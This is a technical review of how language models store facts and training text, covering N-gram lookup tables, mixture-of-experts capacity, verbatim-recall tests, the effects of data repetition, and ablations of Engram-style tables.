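| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, PopQA | 44.2 | 43.7 | 42.3 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GSM8K | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, PopQA | 36.3 | 36.4 | 35.4 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GSM8K | 87.6 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite, PopQA | 26.6 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite, GSM8K | 90.8 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 13.0 |

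At two bits, the models kept nearly all of their PopQA scores. The scores without a table matter here because compressing a table that a model doesn't use would also do no harm. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy on the least popular of five groups of PopQA entities fell from 33.5% to 31.8% at two bits and 30.0% at 1.5, while its accuracy on the most popular group stayed between 68% and 69%. An average over common questions can therefore hide the loss of rare facts. Han and colleagues caution that similar scores don't prove two models equivalent.

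These two bits are a different quantity from Allen-Zhu and Li's. A model that recalls invented facts must hold *at least* as many bits as those facts contain. The compression result shows that a row needs *at most* about 528 bits to keep the benchmark scores roughly where they were. The row could contain much less useful information than that. The code treats the numbers in a row as random draws from a bell curve, so it would compress a row of random noise about equally well.

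Some evidence suggests that the tables hold less than the maximum. With the numbers in its tables simply rounded to 2 bits, plus some extra bits for scales, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still scored 43.1 on PopQA, whereas the dense models filled with biographies lost more than half their capacity at 4 bits. However, the score may also have stayed this high because errors in the 48 rows that the model reads for each token partly cancel out.

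The rows also resemble one another more than independent random rows would. Han and colleagues looked for 16 directions that many frequently read rows share. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's two-token tables, these directions accounted for 19% to 21% of the rows' squared length, compared with about 6% for random vectors. Many rows therefore hold some of the same information, so adding up their sizes would overstate the information in the table.

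### Room for facts and what fills it

Capacity is a limit on how much a model can hold. A model that could hold 16 million bits of invented facts might instead use those parameters for grammar, common phrases or rules that apply to many cases.

Morris and colleagues observed such a change when they trained models on web text instead of random tokens. With a small dataset, the models memorised individual passages. Once the dataset held more information than a model with the same number of parameters could store, the model memorised less about particular passages and its loss on new text began to fall. The researchers suggest that a full model has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns.

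Facts can have patterns too. Basareh and colleagues made some datasets in which half the facts followed from the other half, just as "B is a sibling of A" follows from "A is a sibling of B". Except with the smallest datasets, learning these facts required less model width than learning the same number of unrelated facts. Counting every correct answer as a separately stored fact would overstate how many bits such a model holds.

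The opposite error can occur when a model stores one fact several times. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes models with 35 million parameters that trained on facts about 15,000 invented people. Accuracy was 83.8% when the training text contained only biographies, but 18.8% when it also stated the same facts as questions and answers. The two formats seem to have competed for space, although the second added no new facts.

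Other text can also slow the learning of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies with seven times as much text about people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. At 100 exposures, capacity for the useful facts fell 20-fold. Putting a special marker before each useful passage reduced the drop to 2-fold. Longer training also recovered much of the lost capacity, so the useless text had mainly slowed learning rather than permanently taken up space. Capacity measured on clean facts therefore overestimates what a model will learn from the web.

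Large models may also have more room than encyclopaedic facts can fill. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Even at two bits per number, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables take up about 405 billion bits. The rest of that space could hold rarer facts from the web, set phrases, precomputed intermediate results or duplicated content, or it could be unused. A bit count can't distinguish between these possibilities.

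*Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives an example in which the larger table stayed nearly unused. That table had about 1.8 billion parameters, enough to hold 3.5 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. Deleting it changed the model's loss on prose from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte of text. The report attributes this to the first two layers, which already combined neighbouring tokens before the model used the table. Because the test measured average loss on prose, it could have missed a few rare facts in the table.

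## Testing for specific training passages

A bit count measures how much information a model stores, but not which text that information came from. When the weights and the training text are both public, researchers can test a model for a particular passage by giving it the beginning and measuring the probability it assigns to the true continuation. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of dense models whose developers released the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

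### From token probabilities to whole passages

The simplest version is the exact-match test, in which the model produces its most probable token at every step and fails if its output differs from the training passage by even a comma. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to Pythia, with 32 tokens as the prompt and the next 32 as the target, but questions whether such a strict match is a robust definition of memorization.

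The other version computes the probability of the whole continuation. If a passage has a prompt of *a* tokens and a continuation of *T* tokens, then

$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+T} p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The researchers feed in the true tokens, so one pass through the model gives every factor and the model doesn't have to generate anything. Because the factors multiply, small differences per token become very large over a passage:

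| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Probability of 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.010 nats | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 nats | 0.077 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 nats | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 nats | about 10<sup>−15</sup> |

A model that assigns probability 0.99 to each token of a 50-token passage reproduces the passage more often than not, while a model that assigns 0.90 does so about once in 200 attempts. Their losses on the passage differ by only 0.095 nats per token, less than half of the Switch Transformer's gain from added experts. If the models differed this way on only a few passages, their average losses would be almost the same.

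The same total probability can also come from uneven token probabilities. If a model predicts 49 tokens with certainty and gives the fiftieth, a surname, a probability of 0.005, the passage scores about the same as one in which all 50 tokens have probability 0.90. But the model has learned all of the first passage except the surname. Checking the individual token probabilities distinguishes the two cases.

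Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the exact continuation had a probability of 0.143, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. The exact-match test misses this because choosing the most probable token at each step produces slightly different wording. Including that wording and one other close variant raises the total probability to at least 0.358.

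Adding up the probabilities of all the close variants is hard because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10<sup>12</sup> sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Sampling would take around 100,000 attempts per passage to estimate a probability of 0.001 reliably. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound because this method can miss variants but can't overcount them. OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42% of Wikipedia passages when only exact copies counted and 2.57% when near copies did too.

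Exact-match tests can bias comparisons between model designs. If a mixture of experts stored passages in slightly altered form and a dense model stored fewer passages exactly, the test would count more passages for the dense model.

The text before the prompt can also change a test's result. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored 50,000 web passages for memorization on three dense models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each passage alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one. Passages that scored well above the threshold alone almost never fell below it when a document came first. Those near the threshold often crossed it, more often downward than upward. Longer prompts made the results more stable.

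Their threshold was lenient. It required a log probability above −16 for a 32-token continuation, which is a probability of about one in nine million, or 0.61 per token. Cooper and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.001 for a 50-token continuation, or 0.87 per token. The passages also came from the Pile, a public text collection. The three models may well have trained on the same web pages, but this isn't guaranteed. These results are therefore better evidence about how stable the measurement is than about how much the models memorised.

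### Ruling out other explanations

A model may complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable, so the usual check is to run the same test on unseen passages of the same kind. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) includes a novel that was not in the models' training data, and the models reproduced none of it at any prompt length. With four books from the training data, longer prompts recovered more text, but only up to a point. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether models could complete the last 50 tokens of documents they had invented. The models completed almost none before training on them, and almost none of the held-out documents at any stage.

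A model's failure to reproduce a passage is poor evidence that the passage was absent from its training data, or that the model retained nothing from it. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce all of the first Harry Potter book, but it can't reproduce most passages from Books3, the collection in its training data that contains the book.

Unseen passages are a weak control for text that circulates in many versions. Software licences are the standard example, since a model may have seen hundreds of near copies of one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a stricter control. The researchers found 1,000 sequences that a model could complete, removed every exact occurrence from the training data, and trained a new model on the remaining data. If the new model can still complete a sequence, it must have learned to do so from near copies or general patterns. Earlier researchers had found that models can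 complete some texts word for word without having seen them in that form.

Planting random strings in the training text avoids both problems. If a string consists of 32 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 10<sup>150</sup>, and no near copies exist. The researcher also decides how often the string appears. However, a model can use grammar and word meanings to store an ordinary sentence in fewer bits than a random string of the same length, so the number of repetitions needed to memorize a random string may be a poor guide for prose.

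In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia checkpoints with planted sequences mixed into the data. A sequence had to be repeated a considerable number of times before a model could reproduce it verbatim. Later checkpoints memorised sequences more readily than earlier ones, even when the sequences were unlike the normal training text.

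The training objective can also greatly change recall in models of the same size. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose training text contained passages from old books up to 128 times. The developers used a loss that skips some tokens to keep the models from learning unbroken passages. Even after prompts of up to 5,000 tokens, neither model's output overlapped with the true continuations more than with unrelated texts. The test found no more verbatim recall in the larger model than in the smaller one.

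In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same biology text with the same budget. The first learned only to predict the next token. The second also learned to imitate a search engine that finds similar contexts in the training text and returns the tokens that followed them. On 1,024 training examples, the first model reproduced the next 16 tokens 42.4% of the time, and the second did so 49.7% of the time. When the test hid a four-word span instead, the first model recovered it 22.6% of the time and the second 56.5%. Because the models were the same size, the difference came from the training objective, so a comparison of different designs has to use the same objective for all of them.

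### What larger dense models showed

The best-known results on verbatim recall come from dense models. *ParaPO* (2025) summarises work by Carlini and colleagues (2023) and others, who found that larger models memorise more and that models more readily memorise text repeated in the training data. We would expect both findings if parameters store training text.

These tests can't show whether *added* parameters store training passages, because a larger dense model also does more arithmetic. Ten times the parameters means roughly ten times the FLOPs per token, and either could cause the extra recall. Better general prediction alone would raise recall. Suppose a larger model predicts style and grammar better, and this raises the probability of each token in a half-learned passage from 0.95 to 0.97. The probability of reciting 50 tokens then rises from 0.08 to 0.22, although the model has stored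 nothing more about that passage.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of checkpoints is evidence that this concern is realistic. An early and a late checkpoint of the same Pythia model have the same number of parameters and use the same FLOPs per token, yet the later one memorises new sequences more easily. So a model's quality affects how readily it memorises, even when its parameter count is fixed.

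To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to add parameters without adding computation, then test the model on both text that was in its training data and text that wasn't.

### Repeating the training text

Jha and colleagues came close to doing this in September 2026, but they measured loss instead of recitation. They compared dense models and mixtures of experts with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. In their main design, each expert was a quarter the size of the dense model's feed-forward layer, and the router picked four experts per token, so the active parameter counts matched.

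| Active parameters | Total parameters of the mixtures | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 million | 93 to 765 million | 1.6 billion |
| 200 million | 538 and 931 million | 4 billion |
| 1 billion | 8.5 billion | 20 billion |

Every model of a given active size processed the same total number of tokens, but the researchers varied how many of those tokens were distinct. At 32 repetitions, for example, a model with 80 million active parameters processed the same 50 million tokens 32 times.

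The mixtures began to suffer at 4 repetitions and lost their advantage between 16 and 32. The dense models' loss on new text rose slightly at 8 and sharply only above 64. The researchers trained two of the 80-million designs five times each with different random starting values, and these are the averages:

| | Dense, no repetition | Dense, 32 repetitions | Mixture, no repetition | Mixture, 32 repetitions |
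| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 82 million | 82 million | 244 million | 244 million |
| Loss on training text | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.26 | 3.17 |
| Loss on new text | 4.81 | 5.48 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

Repetition lowered the dense model's training loss by 0.30 nats and the mixture's by 1.09. The mixture learned much more that was specific to the repeated text, with no more active parameters. This is good evidence that added experts can hold training-specific content. If we multiply each fall by the 50 million distinct tokens, the dense model gained about 22 million bits about its training text and the mixture about 79 million. That is roughly 0.3 bits per *total* parameter in both cases. (This is only a rough estimate, since it takes the same design trained without repetition as the baseline.)

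Another comparison suggests that the response to repetition depends on total rather than active parameters. The dense model with 200 million parameters responded about as strongly as mixture-of-experts models with 158 to 244 million total parameters and only 80 million active. Neither training on four times as many tokens nor switching between web pages, code, academic papers and Wikipedia changed the pattern much.

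The researchers also mixed repeated text with fresh web text. When they repeated code, the loss on new code rose as before, but the loss on new web text rose only when code made up at least half of the training tokens. Repeated academic papers did less damage when mixed with more fresh web text. Repetition thus mostly harmed performance on the kind of text that was repeated.

#### Why the mixtures overfit

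Jha and colleagues measured how often the router changed a token's first-choice expert. Between the checkpoints at 5% and 10% of training, about 60% of tokens kept the same first-choice expert, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore processes nearly the same small share of the text on every repetition. Removing a single expert also did more damage after repeated training, particularly in models with many experts.

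With strong dropout, the mixtures beat dense models even at 64 repetitions, though the mixtures still did worse than models trained on fresh text. Silencing the entire output of a layer or expert worked about as well as dropout. Dropout hurt performance when the text was repeated little. Weight decay, gradient clipping and noise in the router had almost no effect. Dropout did not stop the routing from settling, but it made the models depend less on any single expert.

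Dropout removes no parameters from the finished model, so the model still had the capacity to memorise. The amount of passage-specific content it stored depended on the training method.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports much less harm from repetition than Jha and colleagues found. Performance was only slightly lower when mixtures with about 3 billion total parameters reused their data. The likely reason is that these models had more distinct text per parameter. They reused sets of 65 and 114 billion tokens, or about 20 or more tokens per parameter, while Jha and colleagues' 244-million-parameter mixture had 1.6 distinct tokens per parameter at 4 repetitions and 0.2 at 32. Jha and colleagues also suggest that this ratio matters.

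#### From overfitting to recitation

The mixture's training loss of 3.17 nats per token, though low, is still too high for it to recite its average training passage, even after 32 repetitions. At that loss, a typical 50-token passage has a probability of about 10<sup>−69</sup>. The mixture may be able to recite some passages, which the average loss would not show. Models this small need much more repetition to recite almost everything. The training loss of the 80-million-parameter dense model fell below 0.01 nats per token at 512 repetitions, and that of the 200-million-parameter dense model at 160. At a loss of 0.01 nats per token, a model recites 50 tokens with a probability of about 0.6, given the text before them.

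Overfitting also does not show what kind of content a model has stored. The training loss could fall because the model stored sentences, facts, or rules too narrow to work on other text, such as the worked mathematics solutions that mixtures may have memorised.

When the researchers did not repeat any training text, the mixture's loss on new text was still 0.35 nats lower than the dense model's, although web text contains some duplicates of its own. This result matters most for explaining the usual benefit of added parameters. Reciting training passages can't explain the advantage, though stored facts and common phrases could.

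### The missing comparison

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, looked for retained training text without repeating any of it during training. They replaced the feed-forward layers of a 111-million-parameter model with 1 to 32 experts and trained every version on the same tokens. A fixed hash assigned tokens to experts, so the versions did not differ in learned routing. They then measured the finished model's loss on each batch of training text, in the order of training.

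A model's loss on the earliest training batches is about the same as on text it has never seen, because later training has erased the specific effect of those batches. Its loss dips on some later batches, and the size of the dip measures how much batch-specific content the model has kept. Models with more experts had a larger dip. The early batches serve as a control because they are the same kind of text, so general skill would lower the loss on them too.

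Bergsma and colleagues note that with 32 experts, each expert receives only 1/32 of the tokens. The dips occurred roughly where their formula for dense models predicts when there is that much less text per parameter. Models with more experts may therefore retain more of their training text partly because each expert is trained on less text. Like the repeated-data study, this one measured loss, so it isn't known whether the models could recite any of the retained text.

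No published study appears to compare verbatim recall of natural passages across dense models, mixture-of-experts models and models with lookup tables that have the same number of active parameters. The closest result is the phone-book experiment, in which Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models recalled as many random numbers as dense models with the same number of total parameters.

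Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would train a dense model, several mixture-of-experts models with increasing numbers of experts, and several models with N-gram tables of matching total size. All the models would have the same objective and the same text in the same order, with FLOPs per token kept as close as possible. For each design, researchers would plant one set of passages in half of the training runs and a second set in the other half, so that every passage could be tested on models that trained on it and models of the same design that didn't. The number of copies of each passage could range from 1 to 128, as it did for Apertus.

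The score would be the log probability of the true continuation in models that saw the passage, minus its log probability in models that didn't. If added parameters store passages, this difference should grow with total size, and a model should be able to recite a passage after seeing fewer copies of it. If they only improve general prediction, the log probability should rise by about the same amount in both groups. Counting near copies, and testing each prompt alone and after other text, would make the result depend less on exact wording.

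The choice of passages could determine the results for lookup tables. In a random string, almost every sequence of three tokens is unique, so a table row that stores the next token could be enough to continue the string. In ordinary prose, "one of the" has thousands of continuations, and the table has no information about which document the phrase is in. Testing only random strings would therefore make an N-gram table seem far better at storing passages than it is, so the experiment would also need invented stories or unpublished prose.

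## Testing whether a stored answer replaces computation

A table row can help a model even if it holds no passage or fact that a reader would recognise. An ordinary model took about six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales". Cheng and colleagues argue that a lookup can supply much of that result near the start, leaving the later layers free for harder work.

Researchers can test this by adding a table and checking whether the early layers then do less work. They can also switch off the table in a trained model and see which abilities get worse. Cheng and colleagues did both, using two models with equal total and active parameters. Engram-27B has N-gram tables. MoE-27B has none, but its router chooses from 72 experts per layer instead of Engram-27B's 55.

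### Which scores rose

| Benchmark | Dense, 4.1 billion | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Gain from the table | Gain expected from the lower loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| BBH (language and logic problems) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
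| ARC Challenge (school science) | 59.3 | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| CCPM (classical Chinese poetry) | 72.2 | 79.6 | 87.1 | 7.5 | 0.7 |

The last column is a rough estimate. Going from the dense model to MoE-27B lowered the loss by 0.134 nats and raised BBH by 8.1 points. The table lowered the loss by another 0.012 nats, about 9% as much, so a general improvement of the same kind would add about 0.7 points on BBH. Scores may not change linearly with loss, but the estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a gain of 0.7 points from one of 5.0.

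Recall and school arithmetic gained about as much as we would expect from the lower loss. BBH, MMLU and ARC Challenge gained roughly four to seven times as much. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the table mainly added facts, and it fits fairly well with the table storing intermediate results. The largest gain was on CCPM, where the model matches a line of classical poetry to a description in modern Chinese. The wording of those lines is fixed, so stored phrases may explain that gain better than freed layers do.

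Each design had only one training run, and some gains are small in absolute terms. The 3.0 points on HumanEval are five programs out of 164. (The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but in its table that is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.)

The tiny gain on PopQA is a net figure, because Engram-27B's tables replaced 17 experts per layer that would probably have stored facts too. Cheng and colleagues' larger model, Engram-40B, has the same 55 experts but larger tables, with 18.5 billion parameters. It scored higher than Engram-27B by 1.8 points on PopQA, 1.1 on TriviaQA, 1.6 on BBH and 0.2 on MMLU. So when the tables grew without replacing any experts, recall improved about as much as reasoning.

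### Whether the early layers do less work

Cheng and colleagues projected the hidden state after each layer onto the vocabulary, as nostalgebraist had done with GPT-2. They then measured the difference between the resulting prediction and the model's final one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. The divergence was lower in the models with tables, especially in the early layers, so these models got close to their final prediction in fewer layers.

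An early prediction could come close to the final one without freeing any layers. After "Alexander the", a row whose vector points towards "Great" would produce this effect by itself, and the later layers might then just pass the answer along.

The other measurement compares hidden states between the two models. Comparing them number by number would be meaningless, because two separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by comparing similarities between examples. Take the hidden states for "Diana, Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way" at one layer of Engram-27B. Every pair of them has a dot product, and these fill a small table *K*. The same three phrases at a layer of MoE-27B give a table *L*. Then

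$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

HSIC centres both tables around zero, multiplies matching entries and adds the products, so CKA works much like a correlation. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the examples in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Cheng and colleagues measured the similarity between every layer of Engram-27B and every layer of MoE-27B, using the last token of named entities. For each layer of Engram-27B, they took the five most similar layers of MoE-27B and averaged their positions, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 of Engram-27B matched roughly layer 12 of MoE-27B, and many other layers also matched later ones. They conclude that adding the table is functionally equivalent to making the model deeper.

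Averaging five positions can't explain a shift of seven layers, because it doesn't affect layer 5. It does distort the ends of the scale. For example, the first layer can hardly score below 3, the average of layers 1 to 5.

Other limits are more serious. An N-gram table should help most with named entities, so the shift could be much smaller for ordinary words. The exact match is also uncertain if many middle layers of MoE-27B resemble one another. Comparing two copies of MoE-27B trained from different random starting values would show how large a shift can arise by chance.

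A similar arrangement of entities also doesn't show that the table saves seven layers of computation. Training shallower models would test this more directly. If a 23-layer model with a table reasoned as well as the 30-layer model without one, the table would have replaced the missing layers.

An experiment on placement tests the claim more directly. Cheng and colleagues added a single module with 1.6 billion parameters to a 12-layer model and varied its position. The loss was 1.808 without the module and 1.770 with it at layer 2, the best position, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper. A fact that the rest of the model lacks should be about as useful at layer 8 as at layer 2, and the gate would have more context at layer 8. An intermediate result is useful only before the model has computed it, which would fit the decline. However, a later lookup also leaves fewer layers to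 use what it retrieves, which would make stored facts less useful too.

#### Finding things in long texts

Cheng and colleagues also argue that lookups free up attention, which no longer has to join neighbouring words into phrases. They took Engram-27B after 46,000 training steps and MoE-27B after 50,000, when the two had equal loss, and gave both the same further training on long texts. They then tested both models on RULER, a benchmark that hides information in a long text, here about 32,000 tokens.

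| Task | MoE-27B | Engram-27B at equal loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find one item | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Find several items at once | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| Follow a chain of variable assignments | 77.0 | 87.2 |
| List the most frequent words | 73.0 | 98.6 |
| Answer questions | 34.5 | 37.5 |

Stored facts help little with most of these tasks because the answers are in the prompt, and equal loss makes a general advantage unlikely. These results are therefore probably the best evidence that the table does more than store facts. The small differences mean little, though. On question answering, an Engram-27B checkpoint with less training scored 44.0.

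The larger differences have another possible cause. To find a hidden item, attention often has to match a phrase in the question with the same phrase thousands of tokens earlier. At each position, the table adds a vector that depends only on the last two or three tokens. This vector could make phrases easier to match even if its contents were arbitrary.

### Switching the table off

In the second test, Cheng and colleagues set the output of Engram-27B's tables to zero and changed nothing else. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with the largest drop on TriviaQA. It kept 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, with the smallest drop on C3, a Chinese reading test.

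Multiple choice inflates the reading scores somewhat. Guessing alone would keep about 32% of Engram-27B's score on RACE-High, which has four options per question, but almost none of its score on TriviaQA. The 81% retained is still far more than guessing would give, so guessing alone doesn't explain the contrast.

Cheng and colleagues' benchmark results suggest a more limited conclusion than their claim that the module is "the primary repository for parametric knowledge". With its tables off, Engram-27B scores about 15 on TriviaQA. The dense model scores 33.0 with a fraction of the parameters Engram-27B has left, and MoE-27B scores 48.8. A model without tables can therefore hold nearly all of these facts, and Engram-27B depends on its tables because it trained with them. Replacing some experts with tables raised the PopQA score only from 19.2 to 19.4, so the swap seems to have mostly moved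 facts into the tables and added few new ones.

The drop also doesn't establish that the table stored the facts. Suppose the table supplies "Princess of Wales" at layer 2, and an expert at layer 12 stores the names of her sons. Without the table, the hidden state that reaches layer 12 may no longer activate the right part of that expert, so the model would fail the question even though it still stores the answer. Reading comprehension would suffer less because the model can copy the answer from the passage.

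Engram-27B never trained without its tables, so switching them off creates a mismatch with training that can add noise to the results. Cheng and colleagues therefore concentrate on factual recall and reading, where they expect the least noise. This leaves out BBH, a reasoning benchmark on which the table helped a great deal, so the test provides little evidence about whether lookups free layers for reasoning.

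#### Blurring the rows instead

Chen and colleagues found a similar loss of recall in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Setting its tables to zero lowered its PopQA score from 52.4 to 15.6. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. In Han and colleagues' tests, described earlier, arithmetic survived the same removal in this model but not in LongCat-Flash-Lite, so the damage isn't always selective.

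Chen and colleagues also ran a less disruptive test. They compressed the rows to about one bit per number, which made the contents less precise but left the module working. Using the compressed rows only to compute the gates did not lower the PopQA score, but using them only for the vectors that the gates scale lowered it by 4.0 points.

Blurring both lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of entities and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. For example, the original model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, but the compressed one named Ellen Gilchrist. The module was still present, so its sudden absence can't explain this pattern. Recall of rare facts in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash therefore depends on what is in the rows. The experiment still can't show whether a row holds the fact itself or something that a later layer needs to find it.

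### Controls that would settle more

Cheng and colleagues didn't silence an equal share of experts for comparison. Their tables replaced 17 experts per layer, so the matching test would silence 17 of the remaining 55. If TriviaQA scores fell as far as they did with the tables silenced, the tables would be no more a store of facts than the experts are. If recall fell less and reading comprehension fell more, there would be much stronger evidence that the tables and experts do different jobs.

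They also didn't retrain the model after removing the tables. Further training would let the other layers adjust, but the training text would have to leave out the tested facts, or the model could simply learn them again. If recall still returned, the facts must have been in the other layers all along. A lasting loss would be better evidence that they were in the tables.

Another useful control is to train a model with a table of random numbers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* with a model that generates images token by token. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Forcing a trained model's gates to zero raised its FID from 4.89 to 115. But a model trained from the start with its table frozen at random numbers had an FID only 0.10 higher than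 one with a learned table.

A model can depend completely on a module whose learned contents contribute very little. Even if the rows in the module's table are random, they differ from one another, so later layers can use them to identify recent tokens. Those layers also learn to depend on receiving some signal from the module. If performance collapses when the module is removed, that is weak evidence of stored content unless researchers also compare the results with those from a random table.

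The result may not carry over to text. At equal parameter counts, none of Wang and colleagues' models with tables produced better images than the plain generator, whereas Engram-27B did better than MoE-27B on nearly every benchmark. The image model also made little use of the specific row it fetched. Its predictions changed far less when the researchers looked up rows using tokens from other images than when they replaced the trained table with noise. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, blurring the rows was enough to lose rare facts. Training a language model with a frozen random table and testing it on PopQA and BBH would show how much of Engram's benefit comes from learned rows.

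### Metis-1.6 and its nearly closed gates

Some models barely use their tables. Giulianno Vollmer, who built the two Metis-1.6 models alone, reports in *Think Twice* (October 2026) that both learned to keep their gates nearly shut. The larger model, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters outside its table, and Praxis has 2.9 billion. A gate can range from 0 to 1, but the averages after the main training were between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Even after fine-tuning, the table never changed a hidden state by as much as 1% of that state's length.

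Removing the tables therefore barely affected performance. Besides the earlier test on prose, Vollmer measured the loss on text from fine-tuning with the tables deleted. The loss fell slightly for both models, from 1.1844 to 1.1838 nats for Logos and from 1.2813 to 1.2797 nats for Praxis. The released versions have no tables.

Vollmer suggests two reasons. The first is that the first two layers, which are Mamba-2 layers, already combine neighbouring tokens through a short convolution over each token and the three before it. This could well explain why precomputed combinations were of little use, but not why the table held no useful facts. The convolution has only tens of thousands of weights, so it can't store much about millions of N-grams. Any such facts would have to be in other parameters, such as the experts.

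The second suggested reason, that too many N-grams shared a row, is a weak explanation on its own. Each of Logos's tables has about 1.7 million rows. Engram-27B relies heavily on its tables, and its parameter count implies that they are of similar size, with between one million and about two million rows each. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) also cites earlier work in which hashed embeddings performed about as well as ordinary ones, even though different tokens shared vectors.

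They may matter more in Metis-1.6 because of its gate:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)$$

The learned parameters *v* and *b* don't depend on the fetched row, so this gate, unlike Engram's, can't separate good matches from bad ones. If the fetched vectors did slightly more harm than good on average, lowering *b* would reduce the loss, and training would close the gate for useful rows as well. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* credits its gate to Cheng and colleagues, and the model it describes did rely on its table in Han and colleagues' tests.

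The training setup may also have contributed. Vollmer updated Logos's table with a learning rate of 0.00024, while Cheng and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.002, about eight times higher. Training updates rare rows only occasionally, so at a low rate they may not have become useful before the gate closed. An audit also found that the optimiser Vollmer chose for the rest of the model never ran, and *Think Twice* limits its conclusions about architecture to the optimiser that ran instead. Nobody has varied the gate, the learning rate and the Mamba-2 layers separately, so it's unclear which mattered.

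Metis-1.6 shows that a model can train with an N-gram table for hundreds of billions of tokens without coming to depend on it, but this is poor evidence that such tables are useless. When removing a table badly hurts a model's performance, the model probably gained something from the module during training, though not necessarily stored facts.

### Recent tokens without a learned table

Qu and colleagues' method, NGM, adds averaged input vectors to finished models, which gives some idea of how much a table might help without new contents. It adds the averages at layers 2 and 15, the same positions as in Engram-27B. At "Wales", a later layer receives an average of the input vectors for "Princess", "of" and "Wales", but no vector trained for the whole phrase.

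| Benchmark | Engram-27B's gain over MoE-27B | NGM's gain, range over six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBH | 5.0 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 3.4 | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| HumanEval | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
| MATH | 2.4 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| PopQA | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.3 |

On programming and mathematics, NGM's best gains are about as large as Engram-27B's, so a fresh signal about recent tokens might account for much of the benefit there without any stored content. On BBH and MMLU-Redux, Engram-27B gained several times as much as NGM usually did, so the learned rows in its table are a better explanation for those gains. The PopQA comparison is less informative because NGM adds nothing that could hold a new fact, while Engram-27B gained a table but lost experts that could also have held facts.

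These figures come from different models and test settings, so they allow only a rough comparison. For MATH, for example, Qu and colleagues used a 500-question subset. The models' outputs were also partly random, so scores can vary between runs, and Qu and colleagues report the spread over three runs for NGM but not for the original models. A gain of a few points on a small benchmark such as HumanEval could partly reflect a baseline run that happened to score low.

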